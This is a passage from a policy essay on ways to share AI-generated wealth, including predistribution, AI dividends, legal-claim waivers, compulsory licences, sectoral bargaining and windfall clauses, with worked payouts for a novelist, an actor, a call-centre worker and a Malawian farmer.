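The political scientist Jacob Hacker coined the word "predistribution", according to On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*. It means shaping who owns and earns what, so that governments have less inequality to correct with taxes and benefits.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue that sharing the gains from AI is urgent because, by the time voters agree to large payments, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying for them. They also argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need tax revenue from them. If AI companies produced most of the wealth and the state mainly handed it out, people would have less power to object when the state cut their payments. Huang works at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published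 the windfall clause that the essay criticises.

They would give people skills, access to AI tools and computing power, and shares in the companies that benefit. A basic income could count as predistribution too, if it started early enough for people to invest in themselves. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy homes and start businesses.

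Huang and Manning also suggest that a trucking company could give shares to the drivers it replaces, perhaps in return for permission to run driverless trucks. Suppose a company worth $1 billion gives 10% of its shares to 1,000 drivers who each earned $60,000 a year. Each driver would get shares worth $100,000, or 20 months' pay, which would be generous as severance. But if the shares paid a 2% dividend, a driver who kept them would receive $2,000 a year, far too little to replace the lost wages.

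The argument about timing is convincing, since owners will fight harder to keep wealth they already have than wealth they only hope for. But predistribution may not avoid the fight. Someone still has to pay for the computing power or give up the shares, and the essay's own list includes a public wealth fund financed by taxes on AI profits. Training people to use AI also does little for them if the next model can do the work without them.

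Stronger bargaining rights are also a form of predistribution. If a union won two-thirds of the 60 in the first example instead of half, the wage would rise from 70 to 80. Workers would have as much as with a dividend of 10, and the government would not have to collect anything. Workers would also keep a say in how the employer used AI. This only works while their labour is still worth something to the employer, so a dividend works better as a complement to bargaining than as a substitute for it.

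### Should people give up their claims to get a dividend?

AI companies that fund a dividend for everyone may argue that it should also settle legal claims against them over their use of books, privacy violations and broken contracts. A law could grant them this protection by requiring people to waive such claims when they accept the money.

For an author, that could be a bad bargain. At $44 a year, the payments would take 36 years to match a novelist's $1,575 from the Anthropic settlement. At $1,020 a year, they would take about 18 months. A larger dividend would therefore tempt more people to sign, but those who signed would also lose any claims that arose later. People with no savings would find it hardest to refuse.

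A waiver could also make companies more careless. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of leaking the private conversations of a million people, who could each claim $500. Its expected bill is $100 million, so it would save money by spending $50 million to prevent the leak. If 90% of those people have waived their claims, the expected bill falls to $10 million and the company saves money by doing nothing. A data coalition would also lose its leverage, because members who had waived their right to object could no longer withhold their data.

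The law already limits deals that trade rights for a dividend. EU residents can't sign away their data protection rights, and California law voids any contractual waiver of its consumer privacy rights. American employers can't use individual agreements to undercut a union contract, so an actor couldn't trade the union's minimum fee for a digital replica for a dividend. Authors have less protection because copyright owners can generally give up any claims they like.

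A compulsory licence goes further than a waiver because it doesn't need anyone's signature. The licence in Schneier and Raghavan's proposed AI Dividend would cover even the work of an author who never wanted the money. The author could no longer refuse training or charge more for it, but would keep part of their copyright because the licence would not allow a model to reproduce too much of their book.

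Companies have a fair argument for some legal certainty, and they might pay more to get it. A settlement can provide that if it covers specific past conduct, lets people opt out and needs a judge's approval, as the Anthropic settlement did. A yearly government cheque that cancelled unknown future claims would meet none of these conditions.

### What four people would receive

Suppose a novelist, an actor and a call-centre worker live in the United States, and a farmer lives in Malawi. The novelist has one book in the Anthropic settlement. The actor belongs to SAG-AFTRA and earns $1,500 a day, and a studio uses the actor's digital replica for four extra days. The call-centre worker has no union and loses a $40,000 job to AI. The farmer has posted photos of diseased crops online.

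| Route | Novelist | Actor | Call-centre worker | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund at a 5% payout, yearly | $1,020 | $1,020 | $1,020 | $0 |
| 3% tax on $500 billion of AI revenue, shared equally each year | $44 | $44 | $44 | $0 |
| Anthropic settlement, once | $1,575 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Union replica terms, for this film | $0 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Half pay for six months after losing a job to AI | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
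| Windfall clause if one firm earned 2% of gross world product (GWP), shared equally worldwide each year | $32 | $32 | $32 | $32 |

The novelist and the actor gain most from rights they own, and they could also collect a dividend. The call-centre worker has no such right, so losing the dividend would matter more to this worker than to the other two. But even Sanders's full payment would replace only about nine days of the worker's pay, and insurance against job loss would help far more.

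The call-centre worker might also gain from sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, including workplaces with no union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores sectoral bargaining and industry standards boards, which can set minimum conditions across an industry. If a board required employers to give six months' notice before replacing someone with AI, the worker would earn another $20,000 without having to organise a strike at a company that was about to stop needing call-centre staff.

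The farmer gets nothing from any American scheme, and the windfall clause pays nothing until a firm makes enormous profits. If the money then went only to the poorest tenth of the world, a farmer in that group would receive about $320 a year. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that other countries charge their own fees on AI used within their borders, but poor countries would collect very little. If 20 million people spent a total of $50 million a year on AI, a 3% tax would raise 7.5 cents per person. Cheaper access might be worth more. Huang and Manning suggest that AI companies charge less in poorer places. A farmer who paid $5 a month for crop advice instead of $20 would save $180 a year.

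### Rules that let the routes coexist

The simplest safeguard is a law stating that nobody waives a privacy, copyright or contract claim by accepting a dividend. Companies could still settle those claims separately. The same law could bar governments from counting the dividend as income when deciding who gets other benefits. Otherwise, a poor family might lose a dollar of support for each dollar it received.

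Companies should not pay twice for the same thing, but one person can receive both a royalty and a dividend without double counting. The novelist's royalty pays for a book, while an ownership dividend belongs to every resident. If a government instead justified a tax as payment for training data, it could reasonably let companies subtract the royalties they had already paid for that data.

Counting taxes toward a firm's windfall pledge needs more care. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall clause could reduce what a firm owes if its combined clause and tax payments passed some threshold. Suppose a firm earns $2.56 trillion, owes $268 billion under the clause and pays 21% tax, or about $538 billion. Limiting the combined payments to 30% of profit would cut the clause payment to $230 billion. If the government then raised the tax rate to 30%, the firm would owe nothing under the clause,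 and people abroad would lose their share to the US Treasury. A better rule would give credit only for taxes that benefit the same people as the clause.

Labour seats on a public fund's board could make it harder for the fund to raise dividends through job cuts that nobody challenges. One labour member out of seven, as in Sanders's commission, could object to a decision but not block it. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, usually chosen by shareholders, can break a tie. A public fund could require support from at least one labour member before voting for a plan that would cause large layoffs. Some of those members should represent people without unions, since a non-union call-centre worker's interests may differ from a unionised actor's.

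The law also needs to decide who gets paid first when money runs short. In a normal year, a company pays wages, replica fees and royalties before it works out its profit, and a public fund that owns shares gets part of what is left. The order matters most if the company fails. Suppose it has $500 million left and owes $300 million to lenders with a claim on its assets, $50 million in wages and taxes, and $250 million in royalties. Under the usual American order, the lenders, workers and tax office would be paid in full, creators would get 60 cents on the dollar, and the public fund would get nothing. If creators were paid first, they would get the full $250 million, but the lenders would lose $50 million, and the workers and tax office would get nothing. Lenders would also charge other AI companies more for loans.
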